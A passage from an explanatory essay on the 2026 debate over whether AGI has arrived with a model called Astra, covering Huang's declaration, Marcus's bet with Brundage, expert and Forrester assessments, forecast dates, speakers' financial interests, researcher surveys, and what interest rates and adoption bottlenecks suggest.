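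OpenAI's charter sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Being an agent is necessary to meet this standard but not sufficient. By OpenAI's own account, its automated research intern needs people to set priorities and judge results, so it falls short of the definition.

Marcus replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had already argued more generally that claims of AGI's arrival confuse success on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole.

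Marcus has named tasks that would change his mind. At the end of 2024, he bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. If AI succeeds, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it fails, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is fair only if the chance of success is at least 91%.

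After Astra's release, Marcus wrote in a post reproduced in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of his ten tasks. That was already debatable, because Astra had learned unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people, though those games are much simpler than commercial ones. Another task is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and OpenAI used Astra to do this for its Navier-Stokes proof. Marcus's list is a useful test because he wrote it in advance. But few people could write a prize-winning screenplay, so a system could complete fewer than eight tasks and still match most people.

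The AGI Society, which organizes the field's research conference, compared Astra with a long list of tests proposed over the decades. It found that no test for AGI was generally accepted and that nobody had tested Astra for many of the proposed abilities. It also warned against crediting one system with the achievements of several. For example, a stronger internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof, which Astra only formalized and verified.

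The society lists OpenAI's own scores for Astra. The model got 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% and 41.4% on two tests of agents, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. Astra therefore had plenty of room to improve on tests of agents when Huang declared that AGI had arrived. The tests differ in difficulty, however, so the scores don't prove that Astra is worse at agent tasks than at mathematics.

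Forrester, a research and consulting company, agreed with Huang, with reservations. In August 2025 it had defined AGI as software that can autonomously pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It now judges that Astra has reached the first of four stages, "competent" AGI, which works within a specific domain and under close supervision. This stage is hard to reconcile with Forrester's definition, which includes autonomy across domains. Forrester also says the stage came a year earlier than anyone thought remotely possible, although its own forecast had been 2026 to 2030.

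Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google puts the date earlier still. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things, even if badly. Ben Goertzel, an early AGI researcher who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

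The table compares these positions. Much of the disagreement about dates is about which milestone each person is dating.

| Who | Date | Milestone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agüera y Arcas | Several years ago | An open-ended range of abilities |
| Huang | September 2026 | None given |
| Brockman | About now | Most people's idea of AGI |
| Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 (April median) | Automated Coder |
| Hassabis | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | AGI |
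| Lifland | Mid-2030 (April median) | Automated Coder |
| Marcus | Not yet | AGI, probably with a different design |

### Who gains from each forecast

Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that agents run on, and his post also mentioned that 400,000 more of them were about to come into use. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion in shares of its customers. Brockman and Hassabis help run companies that sell agents. Forrester ended its article by offering clients a planning session.

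People who reject the route claim may have interests too. LeCun and Sutton have founded companies to develop other designs, and would find it harder to raise money if investors thought today's agents only needed more training. Marcus is well known for criticizing language models, so his reputation depends partly on their falling short.

These interests are a reason to ask for definitions and evidence, but they don't show that anyone is wrong. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more informative because they are unlikely to be only advertising. Huang admitted that agents could not build Nvidia. On the day of his September post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

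### Surveys and markets

People often cite a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) as evidence that researchers doubt the field's current direction. Asked how likely it was that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, 76% of the 475 researchers who took part answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey question isn't about agents, so people who disagree about them could have given the same answer. Hassabis, who thinks that agents are the path to AGI but that one or two new ideas may be missing, could have answered "unlikely", and so could LeCun, who thinks that today's agents are a dead end. Someone who expected better scaffolds or new training methods to close the gap might have too, depending on what they took "scaling" to include. The survey also came before most of the progress that led forecasters to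 change their dates in 2026.

A survey about agents would need to ask about each claim separately. It could first ask whether a system that only answers questions could ever count as AGI, and then whether agents built on language models will develop into AGI if researchers can add new components. It should also give all respondents the same definition of AGI.

Share prices reflect another kind of forecast, made by investors who lose money when they are wrong. On the first trading day after Huang's declaration, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, a data-center company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. An analyst told Roytburg that investors were responding to OpenAI having the best model again.

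Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide because they depend on which companies earn the profits. He prefers real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Expected growth should push these rates up, because people who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow more to invest. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors believed in the 10% growth that some heads of AI companies talk about, real rates would be near 10%.

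Real interest rates are nowhere near that level, though they have risen three to four points since 2021. Halperin attributes some of this rise to spending on data centers. Roytburg also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that interest rates on long-term US government debt tend to fall when a company releases a major model, on average by over 0.1 points. Investors seem to have expected more from each model than they got.

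Market prices reflect expected growth, though, and AGI could arrive without much growth at first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI a transformative technology, but argue that its effects will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by its capabilities. They say many heads of AI companies believe instead that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Both transformed economies and were still "normal" technologies in their sense.

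Suppose an insurer takes 20 days to settle a claim. An employee works on it for two hours, and the rest of the time is spent waiting for documents and signatures. If an agent did the employee's work in two minutes, the customer would still wait almost 20 days. To shorten the wait much, the insurer has to change who may approve a payment, which may require new rules, new contracts and someone willing to take the blame for mistakes.

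Kapoor and his co-authors see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks, which is a more direct problem for forecasts of AGI itself. Most of the evidence behind the 2026 revisions comes from programming, where agents can check their work by running tests. If the gap keeps growing, Kokotajlo could be right to expect the Automated Coder in 2028 but still be many years too early in predicting an AI that matches experts at everything else.
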